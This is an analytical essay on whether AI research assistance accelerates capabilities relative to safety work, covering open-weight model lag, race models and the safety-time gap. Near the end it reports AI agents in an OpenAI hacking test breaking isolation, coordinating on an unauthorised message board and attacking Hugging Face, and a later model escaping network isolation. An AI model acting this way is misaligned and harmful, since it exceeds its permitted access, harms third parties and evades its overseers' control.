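Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a rough guide to the followers' progress. Many of the best come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of these companies combined, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

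In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months.

Assistants improved a great deal over those months, so if they helped followers more than leaders, the lag should have shrunk. It didn't, although a change of one month is too small to mean much. The leaders use assistants too, including unreleased ones better than any their followers can buy. But a steady lag is not very reassuring, because if the frontier moves faster and followers stay four months behind, followers are also moving faster.

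Four months may be too low an estimate of the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot easily train for, and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which are among the more dangerous capabilities.

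That fits Dario Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that only ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, and takes this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. Epoch AI's later measurement suggests that the lead in cyber capabilities shrank less than the general benchmarks implied.

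All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which can be longer. Moonshot's models gained 3.4 points on Epoch AI's index between late January and late April 2026, and at that pace, gaining 8 points would take six or seven months.

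### How fast catching up gets cheaper

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, and estimates of how fast differ by a factor of twenty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of the low estimates, which put algorithmic improvement at about three- or fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives the high estimates, with the training compute needed for a given score falling 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

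Much of the difference comes from what people are measuring. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute to reach a score first, and a follower reaches it a year later with 50. Catch-up progress is then twentyfold. But the follower knew that the score was possible and may have trained on the laboratory's model, so the laboratory's own algorithms may not be twenty times as efficient at the frontier. An often-cited threefold estimate also covers only the initial training of models up to 2023, so it leaves out fine-tuning, which has become much more important.

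The rest comes from the method. For each score, MIRI's author tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was about 60-fold. As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second, released seven and a half months after the first, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a decline of roughly 40-fold a year.

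The method always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, so one mistaken estimate can change the result a lot. With the least certain estimates included, one score level gave an impossible rate of more than 10¹⁶-fold a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer. The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

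Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this progress may come from better data. If so, a coding assistant helps small laboratories and hobbyists less than access to good data, including answers from stronger models.

### One graphics card and five thousand chips

Suppose a hobbyist with a single gaming graphics card and a funded company with 5,000 data-centre chips and no safety staff have the same AI assistant. Both want to train a model as good as GPT-5 a year after OpenAI released it.

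The table shows how long the final training run would take them. The times are based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, the chip speed assumed above, and the assumption that the card is a quarter as fast as an H100.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Company with 5,000 chips | Hobbyist with one card |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 21,000 years |
| 3-fold | 4 months | 7,000 years |
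| 20-fold | 19 days | 1,000 years |
| 60-fold | 6 days | 350 years |

The hobbyist cannot do the training run at any of these rates, and a card that size couldn't hold such a model in memory. The company can afford the run itself, which at the 20-fold rate would cost about $7 million at rental prices. Experiments add to that cost, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

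The company's main constraint may therefore be engineering labor. Suppose it needs nine months of engineering and three months of waiting for experiments and the final run. An assistant that doubles the speed of the engineering cuts the total from twelve months to seven and a half, which brings the company much closer to a dangerous capability. The hobbyist saves the same four and a half months but is hardly any closer, because the hobbyist's project takes centuries.

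A company with that much money could hire some engineers instead, but the best are scarce and the leading companies outbid everyone else for them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI. An AI assistant is therefore more valuable to a company that has trouble hiring than to the leaders.

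The company can get past all four barriers without a safety team, and probably without breaking a law. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, but most such measures are still voluntary.

A hobbyist could still be dangerous by downloading a capable model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, at least on benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. AI research assistance matters little here, because the company that released the model had already done the research.

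Hobbyists might also find something new. *HIA and X-risk part 2* contrasts scaling up proven ideas, which needs large and visible resources, with exploratory research, which can be done on ordinary computers and is hard to regulate. Programs like autoresearch make small experiments much easier to run, and with thousands of people running them, a few may find improvements that also work on large models. Somebody has to test the improvements on larger and larger models to find out which ones do, and a hobbyist needs a company with chips to do that.

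## Shared research software, models and data

Anyone can download autoresearch, and it runs on PyTorch, a free library that engineers at Facebook first wrote. Most machine-learning research starts from shared work like this. It saves both university safety teams and capabilities researchers from writing their own training code. If a company withheld its AI assistant from capabilities researchers, they would still have all of this shared work.

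### What researchers share

Training libraries compute updates to a model's parameters and divide the work among many chips. Serving libraries run a finished model and handle many requests at once. Researchers also share models, datasets, interpretability tools and evaluation suites (test questions with code to score the answers).

Much of this is on Hugging Face, a website where more than 18 million people share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

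Many software projects now also include a file called AGENTS.md, which tells AI coding agents how to install the program and run its tests. New users once had to learn this by trial and error or from a colleague. With such a file, researchers can have an agent run a tool they have never used, so each shared tool becomes useful to more people in both fields.

### Capabilities work that helps safety

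Capabilities research has large side benefits for safety research because both use the same kinds of models and chips.

Attention is the step in which a language model compares each word with the others. Older programs wrote the whole table of comparisons to the chip's slower memory and then read it back. FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford released in 2022, does the calculation in blocks small enough for the fast memory and gets the same result. It made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast. A year later, researchers at Berkeley released vLLM, a serving library that wastes less memory on each request, so a chip can handle two to four times as many.

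Suppose a safety team wants to test whether a model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching, which takes 200,000 conversations and costs $3,000. A serving library that doubles the requests each chip can handle halves the bill, or lets the team run twice as many conversations for the same money. A company with millions of customers saves far more, and can also use the library to generate the many attempts that reasoning models make during training.

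Safety researchers depend even more on open models. They have to read and change the numbers inside a model to study how it works internally. A company that sells access to a closed model usually gives customers little control over the underlying technology, as Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* explains. Open models also help developers who are behind catch up with the leading ones.

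### Safety work that helps capabilities

Training from human feedback is the best-known spillover in the other direction. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked them which clip was closer to what they wanted. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then used its predictions to reward the robot. Paul Christiano, who worked on this at OpenAI, wanted a basic method that safety researchers could later extend to tasks that people find hard to judge.

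OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It used the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

Critics blame research on human feedback for much of ChatGPT's effect on AI development. One guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano thought that the chat format and easy access mattered more. In a passage that Conjecture quotes, he says that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as using human feedback, and that others would increasingly have developed the human feedback method anyway. He guessed that his work on human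 feedback and early language models made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Conjecture replies that few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT and the market put little pressure on them, so even an obvious idea could have gone unused for some time. Neither view can be tested, and Christiano was judging his own work. But his estimate is plausible if another laboratory would have used human feedback within a year or so, because it was only one of many things that improved models.

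Conjecture also argues that small advances compound, so a little progress now can bring a catastrophe much closer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected in the comments that this doesn't follow if capabilities grow exponentially. If they double every year and a new method adds 2 percent at once, every later level arrives log₂(1.02) years sooner, or about ten days, however early the method appears. Those ten days are the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. An early advance would save more time than a late one if growth were faster than exponential, because the first doublings would then be the slowest.

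An interpretability finding helped researchers design H3, a language-model architecture from December 2022. Anthropic's researchers had found that language models contain "induction heads", parts that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The H3 team turned this finding into a simple test. Earlier alternatives to attention did badly on it, so the team built one that did well. The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, while H3's grows only slightly faster than the length itself. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, attention needs 100 times the compute and H3 about 13 times.

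In 2023, safety researchers could still say that no such idea had reached the best models. But the Mamba architecture later built on H3's design, and Nvidia has used Mamba layers in its Nemotron models. It is unclear how much of this depended on Anthropic's finding, since H3's designers might have thought of another test.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the broader claim that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis as interpretability, and people often do such analysis in order to build a better model, so not all of these improvements are spillovers from safety research.

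### Who gains from a shared tool

Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research and 500 do safety research, and a free tool saves each of them 10 percent of their time. (These figures are invented.) Over a year, the capabilities field saves 1,000 years of work and the safety field saves 50. Opponents of releasing the tool can point out that the larger field gains twenty times as much in total.

Each researcher gains the same amount in both fields. A task that took a day now takes 0.9 days, so each researcher's output rises by about 11 percent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11) if the time saved goes into more research. The capabilities field therefore still produces 20 times as much as the safety field.

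The timing of dangerous capabilities depends more on the proportional gain in research than on the total gain. If a capability takes a fixed amount of research, its date depends on how many times faster the field goes, and the same is true of safety methods. The totals differ mostly because one field was larger to begin with. An equal proportional gain still brings the danger sooner, but it doesn't give capabilities research a larger share of the work.

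A small field without engineers may gain more per person from shared software than a frontier laboratory does. The laboratory employs people to write and maintain its tools, so a free library may only replace something it already has. A researcher on a safety team of four might spend every Friday getting experiments to run, and a good library could save her most of that day.

Some safety researchers gain nothing because their work is mathematical or conceptual and they run few experiments. The table shows how these differences affect the ratio of output between the two fields. Output is measured in years of work at the old pace.

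| Who saves time | Capabilities output | Safety output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 500 | 20.0 |
| Everyone saves 10% | 11,111 | 556 | 20.0 |
| Safety researchers save 20%, others 10% | 11,111 | 625 | 17.8 |
| Everyone saves 10% except 6,000 capabilities researchers who already have such a tool | 10,444 | 556 | 18.8 |
| Everyone saves 10% except half of the safety researchers | 11,111 | 528 | 21.1 |
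| Only safety researchers save 10% | 10,000 | 556 | 18.0 |

A tool's purpose can also affect who benefits most from it. A faster training library helps anyone who trains models, but a collection of transcripts in which models lied to their users is mainly useful to people who study lying.

If five safety researchers spent a year writing the tool, their field would gain about 56 researcher-years of extra output every year, so the project is well worth their time whether or not they publish the tool. But the ratio falls from 20 to 18 if they keep it within the safety field, and stays at 20 if they publish it.

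### Whether to publish safety tools

Safety researchers disagree about whether to accept that cost, and they have argued about it most over interpretability.

Supporters of openness point out that the field is small. If researchers share a tool only with people they know, they lose the newcomers and university groups who might have improved it and the critics who might have found its faults. People early in their careers also need publications to get jobs and grants. Some interpretability researchers even welcome attention from capabilities researchers, because anyone who switches to interpretability probably does more for safety than before.

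Opponents answer that most people who read a machine-learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment, and that nobody can take a publication back. They also worry that developers will train models against published tests for deception, as they could with capability evaluations. The models might then learn to avoid only the kinds of deception the tests cover, which keeping some tests unpublished would help reveal.

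Interpretability research had done little to improve leading models by 2023. Supporters of openness can take this as a sign that publishing it does little harm, while critics can reply that it had done little for safety either. Tools good enough to find deception in a model would probably also help engineers improve it, so the harmless record of weak tools is a poor guide to the effects of stronger ones.

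It is also unclear how much time secrecy gains. Conjecture says that for a few years only a small group around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew the trick of asking models to think step by step. It thinks the delay before this became public "drastically slowed down progress". Shah asked why anyone should believe that. The models of the time may have been too weak to benefit much from the trick.

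One compromise is to decide case by case whether to publish. A probe, a small program that detects from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, reveals little about how to build a better model. A discovery about how models store information could reveal much more, so researchers might first show it to a few trusted colleagues. This is hard for independent researchers, who may not know whom to trust, and the field has no well-established agreement not to use such work for capabilities. Others think the choice of project matters more than secrecy, since a researcher whose results would be too dangerous to publish could usually have worked on something else.

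The case for publishing probes, evaluation suites and similar tools is probably stronger, because frontier laboratories can write their own versions and small safety teams often can't. The case is weaker for the rare result that changes how people design models, and researchers may not recognise such a result before publishing it.

### Dependence on a few hosts

Much of the field relies on one company's site, Hugging Face, to find published tools. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would continue to support models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

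The US Justice Department is looking into whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia could keep its promises and still favour its own products. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a fear that models on the site will run fastest on Nvidia's chips. Huang's statement also doesn't mention how the site will rank search results. Nvidia is already the site's largest contributor of open models and data, and a student looking for a small model to study will probably try one of the first few listed.

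Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November with the purchase still pending, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that his company would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*.

Another shared tool is in the same position as Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* says that the Department of Justice has also looked into Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, whose software runs supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep supporting that software too. Users of Cursor, a coding assistant, are due to lose access to OpenAI's models in the product after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. OpenAI said it would withdraw the models because it could not be sure that the new owner would honour its contract.

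In July, Nvidia signed an open letter arguing that open models make businesses less likely to become locked into a single provider, Business Standard reports. This is true of the models themselves, which are easy to copy. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a safety team can keep the few models it needs on an ordinary disk. But the team can't copy all 3 million models, or easily replace the site where other researchers look for its work. A frontier laboratory has its own models and storage, so it would lose much less if the site got worse.

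## What makes a developer reckless, and whether assistance changes it

AI assistance gives reckless developers better tools. It may also change how many developers are reckless, because it can narrow or widen the gaps between rivals.

### Recklessness as conduct

A developer is reckless, whatever its intentions or public statements, if a careful developer with the same knowledge would have acted differently. The cause can be ignorance, indifference or a race with competitors.

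An ignorant developer does not know the risk. For example, a start-up might release a model without knowing that it is good at breaking into computers, because nobody there thought to check. The release is reckless if a careful developer would have checked, but not if nobody could have foreseen the danger. Cases in between are harder to judge because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

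An indifferent developer knows the risk and doesn't care, perhaps because other people would suffer most of the harm.

A racing developer knows the risk and would rather avoid it, but fears that a rival will get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But the paper argues that racing makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, and makes rivals more likely to race.

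AI assistance could reduce recklessness that comes from ignorance, since an assistant can write safety tests and explain known dangers. But it also lets people build systems without learning what experienced engineers know about how those systems fail. It won't make an indifferent developer care about safety, and its effect on racing between developers depends on which of them have it.

Suppose a laboratory publishes respected research on detecting deception in models. It plans eight weeks of tests for its new model, hears that a rival will release one in three weeks, and stops testing after three. Its publications suggest that it understands the risk, but they don't make this model safer. Stopping early was reckless if the last five weeks included the only test of whether the model evades its monitoring. A careful developer might also have dropped those weeks if they would only have repeated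 earlier tests.

The laboratory might argue that a delay would have let a less careful rival take the lead. That is a good defence only if the laboratory's haste made the overall outcome safer.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

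The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins with a safety level of

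s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1,

where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

The formula follows from the choice facing the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, it has to lower its own to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore prefers to overtake, and the leader loses the race, whenever s is above Δ/e.

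Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. The leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.28 for letting the leader win.

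The leader in this example is reckless by the definition above. If it could commit to total safety, its rival would need a safety level of just under 0.7 to win, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 30 percent. But the leader's expected payoff would also fall, from 0.5 to about 0.28, so it races. This result depends on the rival having the same values. An indifferent rival might take no precautions at all, which would strengthen the laboratory's defence of its shortened tests.

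Enmity matters as much as the gap. Halving it from 0.6 to 0.3 would make the leader completely safe. Having more teams also raises the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 48 percent with two teams and 72 percent with five, because the top two of five are usually closer together.

### What assistance does to the gap

The table applies the formula to different ways of supplying an assistant, with enmity still at 0.6. The capability gains are invented and the percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so only the direction of the changes is informative.

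| Who has the assistant | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Both teams, but it helps the rival more | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 83% |
| Both teams, and it adds 20 percent to each | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Only the leader | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17% |

An assistant sold to every laboratory therefore makes the leading one less careful if it narrows that laboratory's lead. If the leader keeps the assistant to itself, it becomes more careful, which supports the argument that a private lead gives a laboratory time for safety.

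But selling an assistant widely narrows the gap only if it helps weaker teams more than stronger ones. That is plausible for a company that has trouble hiring engineers, but so far open-weight models have stayed about four months behind the best closed ones while assistants have improved.

Even a small private lead could matter in a close race. Suppose total safety requires a six-month lead and the leader is two months ahead, so its safety level is a third. In the earlier example, four months' exclusive use of a better model added about 26 days to the lead. The same gain here would raise the safety level to nearly a half, if the leader spent the extra time on safety.

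Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger falls as capability becomes more important to winning than skipping precautions. But if everyone uses the same assistant and gets equally good code, engineering skill may matter less, and cutting tests short becomes one of the few ways left to get ahead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) similarly find in *AI Safety and Competition* that when moving first brings an advantage, firms are more likely to release AI too early if their technologies are alike.

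### When a narrow gap is safer

These results depend on several assumptions that may not hold, and changing them can reverse the effect of the gap.

The formula assumes that teams know how far apart they are, which is unlikely when the best AI systems are unreleased. In another version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and its safety level rises with that capability, whatever the actual gap. A tool that made every team 20 percent more capable would then make them all more careful, except any that were already completely safe.

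Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the most capable team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how much a small advantage improves a team's chance of winning. If one of two evenly matched teams gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance rises from 50 percent to 55 percent when m is 2, and to 88 percent when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a team's chances more. When luck matters a lot, a narrow gap puts less pressure on the leader to cut corners.

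In the original model, the team that is behind never causes a disaster. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), either side can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are bitter rivals and the weaker one is fairly capable, the weaker one deploys early because that is its best chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Selling an assistant to a desperate and nearly level rival could therefore reduce the danger.

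*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research. If the risk is high enough, the firms can settle into a pattern in which the one behind always races and the leader pauses once it is a certain distance beyond the safety research. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond the safety research.

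A tie can therefore make joint restraint possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In this model, a laboratory that secretly uses its best AI to speed up research could make the race more dangerous, contrary to the simple formula.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an extreme case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so there is no prize for speed, and each bears all of the danger its research adds. The laboratories slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common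 rule, they would take 69 months. Selling every laboratory the same assistant falls well short of sharing all findings, because each laboratory keeps what it discovers with the assistant to itself.

The number of serious competitors has a more consistent effect than the gap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that as more firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people), each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

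Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources always make the technology arrive sooner, but that their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, they can reduce the risk because each firm spends some of them on safety. If an assistant works like an extra resource, selling it to three established laboratories may be safer than selling it to anyone who might become a competitor.

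In Gan's model, too, adding laboratories raises total risk in the calibrated cases, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same except in some cases where capabilities are private. So I think assistance is more likely to increase recklessness by bringing new companies into the race than by narrowing the gaps between existing ones. The cost of compute limits how many new companies can enter.

### Evidence that competition changes conduct

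Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

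The results did not support the main predictions. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

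The game supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking. It is weaker evidence about recklessness, because the players risked their own winnings and not other people's safety. If falling behind makes people take risks, a laboratory's private lead could make its rivals less careful while giving the laboratory more time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is evidence from a real developer. In earlier versions, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles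 Armstrong and colleagues' formula because the company's caution now depends on the size of its lead.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that does not speak for Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

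The change is good evidence that competition affects what a safety-minded developer is willing to promise. It doesn't show that Anthropic then skipped a test or released something a careful developer would have held back. The company later delayed a training run by at least six weeks, though it hadn't promised to. Competition is also a convenient explanation for a company that has commercial motives to avoid commitments.

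Still, dropping the pledge had a downside. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that they slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Anthropic's argument for a collective solution is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that one company's promise is worthless.

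The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence of how a developer acts, rather than what it promises. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI wrote in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and that it moved to contain them.

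METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

OpenAI's isolation failed, and the attack harmed another company. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test, which is a serious monitoring failure. The incident doesn't show that competition caused these failures, because the controls might have been just as weak without it. Running the test was not reckless in itself, because careful developers also test models for hacking ability. Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on whether a careful developer would have run so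 many agents with those controls, given what OpenAI knew at the time.

Another OpenAI model broke through its network isolation in September. OpenAI knew more by then, and a careful developer would have tightened its controls after July, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for the later failure. In both incidents the models acted with far more independence than an assistant has, so neither is evidence that human-led assistance makes developers reckless.

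## What faster capabilities research does to the time left for safety

A developer that wants to be careful needs safety methods that work on the system it is building. If those methods aren't ready, it can wait or go ahead without them, and waiting is harder when a rival is close behind. Developers face this choice sooner when capabilities research speeds up. Faster safety research can make up for that, but AI assistance can't speed up every part of safety work.

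### Two clocks

A simple model of the safety gap compares when a dangerous capability arrives with when the safety methods needed for it are ready.

Suppose a dangerous capability is D years away at today's pace. Researchers supply part of the progress towards it, at a rate r, and growth in compute supplies the rest, at a rate g, with r + g = 1. If AI assistance makes the researchers' part a times as fast, the capability arrives after

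D/(a·r + g) years.

The safety methods need W years of work that assistance can make m times as fast, and L years that nothing can shorten, such as the wait for a law to take effect. They are ready after

L + W/m years.

The safety gap is the second date minus the first.

The speed-up *a* applies to the progress researchers contribute, so it is smaller than the speed-up in their output. With the exponent of 0.4 from the earlier example, researchers would have to produce 5.7 times as much for *a* to equal 2.

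The table compares two safety programmes. One has three fixed years and eight years of work, and the other has six fixed years and five years of work. In both cases, the danger is assumed to be ten years away, with researchers and compute each supplying half of the progress. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Danger arrives after | L = 3, W = 8 | L = 6, W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 10 years | 1 year late | 1 year late |
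| Only capabilities research speeds up (a = 2) | 6.67 years | 4.33 years late | 4.33 years late |
| Both speed up equally (a = m = 2) | 6.67 years | 0.33 years late | 1.83 years late |
| Safety speed-up that keeps the gap at one year (a = 2) | 6.67 years | m = 1.7 | m = 3 |
| Safety speed-up that closes the gap (a = 2) | 6.67 years | m = 2.2 | m = 7.5 |

Without assistance, both programmes take 11 years and finish a year late. The same doubling on both sides shortens the delay for one programme and nearly doubles it for the other.

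### Why equal speed-ups are not neutral

AI assistance can't speed up the growth of compute, which partly determines when dangerous capabilities arrive, or the parts of safety work that take a fixed amount of time. If it speeds up the rest of capabilities and safety work equally, the side whose progress depends less on what assistance can't speed up gains more.

With these numbers, doubling both speeds leaves the gap unchanged if about 4.3 of the 11 years are fixed. The gap narrows if fewer years are fixed and widens if more are. The result also depends on how much of the progress comes from compute. If researchers supplied all of the progress, the danger would arrive after five years instead of 6.67, and even the programme with three fixed years would be two years late.

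A larger acceleration can make the target impossible to reach. METR's estimates imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the whole frontier moved at that pace, the danger would arrive after 5.9 years. The first programme could still be ready in time with a speed-up of about 2.8. No speed-up would make the second ready in time, because its fixed time alone is six years.

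In the model, the fixed time and the work come one after the other, which is often too pessimistic. A parliament can debate a law while researchers develop the tests that the law will require. If the second programme's six fixed years overlapped completely with its five years of work, it would be ready after six years, in time for a danger that arrives after 6.67 years. Starting the slow parts early would then save more time than doing the rest of the work seven times faster.

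The model also leaves out the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to favour speed, because some of those people will die before advanced AI arrives.

### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the scarcest resource in alignment is serial time, meaning time for research steps that must be done one after another. In his simplified example, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 can only be split into four pieces of 25 years each, so they take at least 25 years no matter how many people work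 on them.

Soares is answering people who defend their work on the grounds that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks they use up time needed for work that must be done in sequence, to get work that many people could have done side by side later. In his example, AGI is 26 years away and alignment needs 25 years of sequential work, which leaves one year to spare. Making AI progress 4 percent faster would use up that year. Research that brought AGI two years closer would be fatal, even if it also completed all 900 years of the work that can be divided among people.

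He expects such long pieces because of historical examples. Some advances, such as Einstein's general relativity, seem to need a person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Whole fields can also form around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough to see the problem and is young enough to try something else. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that any number of researchers could fit them into five years. He thinks research based on observing how current models behave is much easier to divide up.

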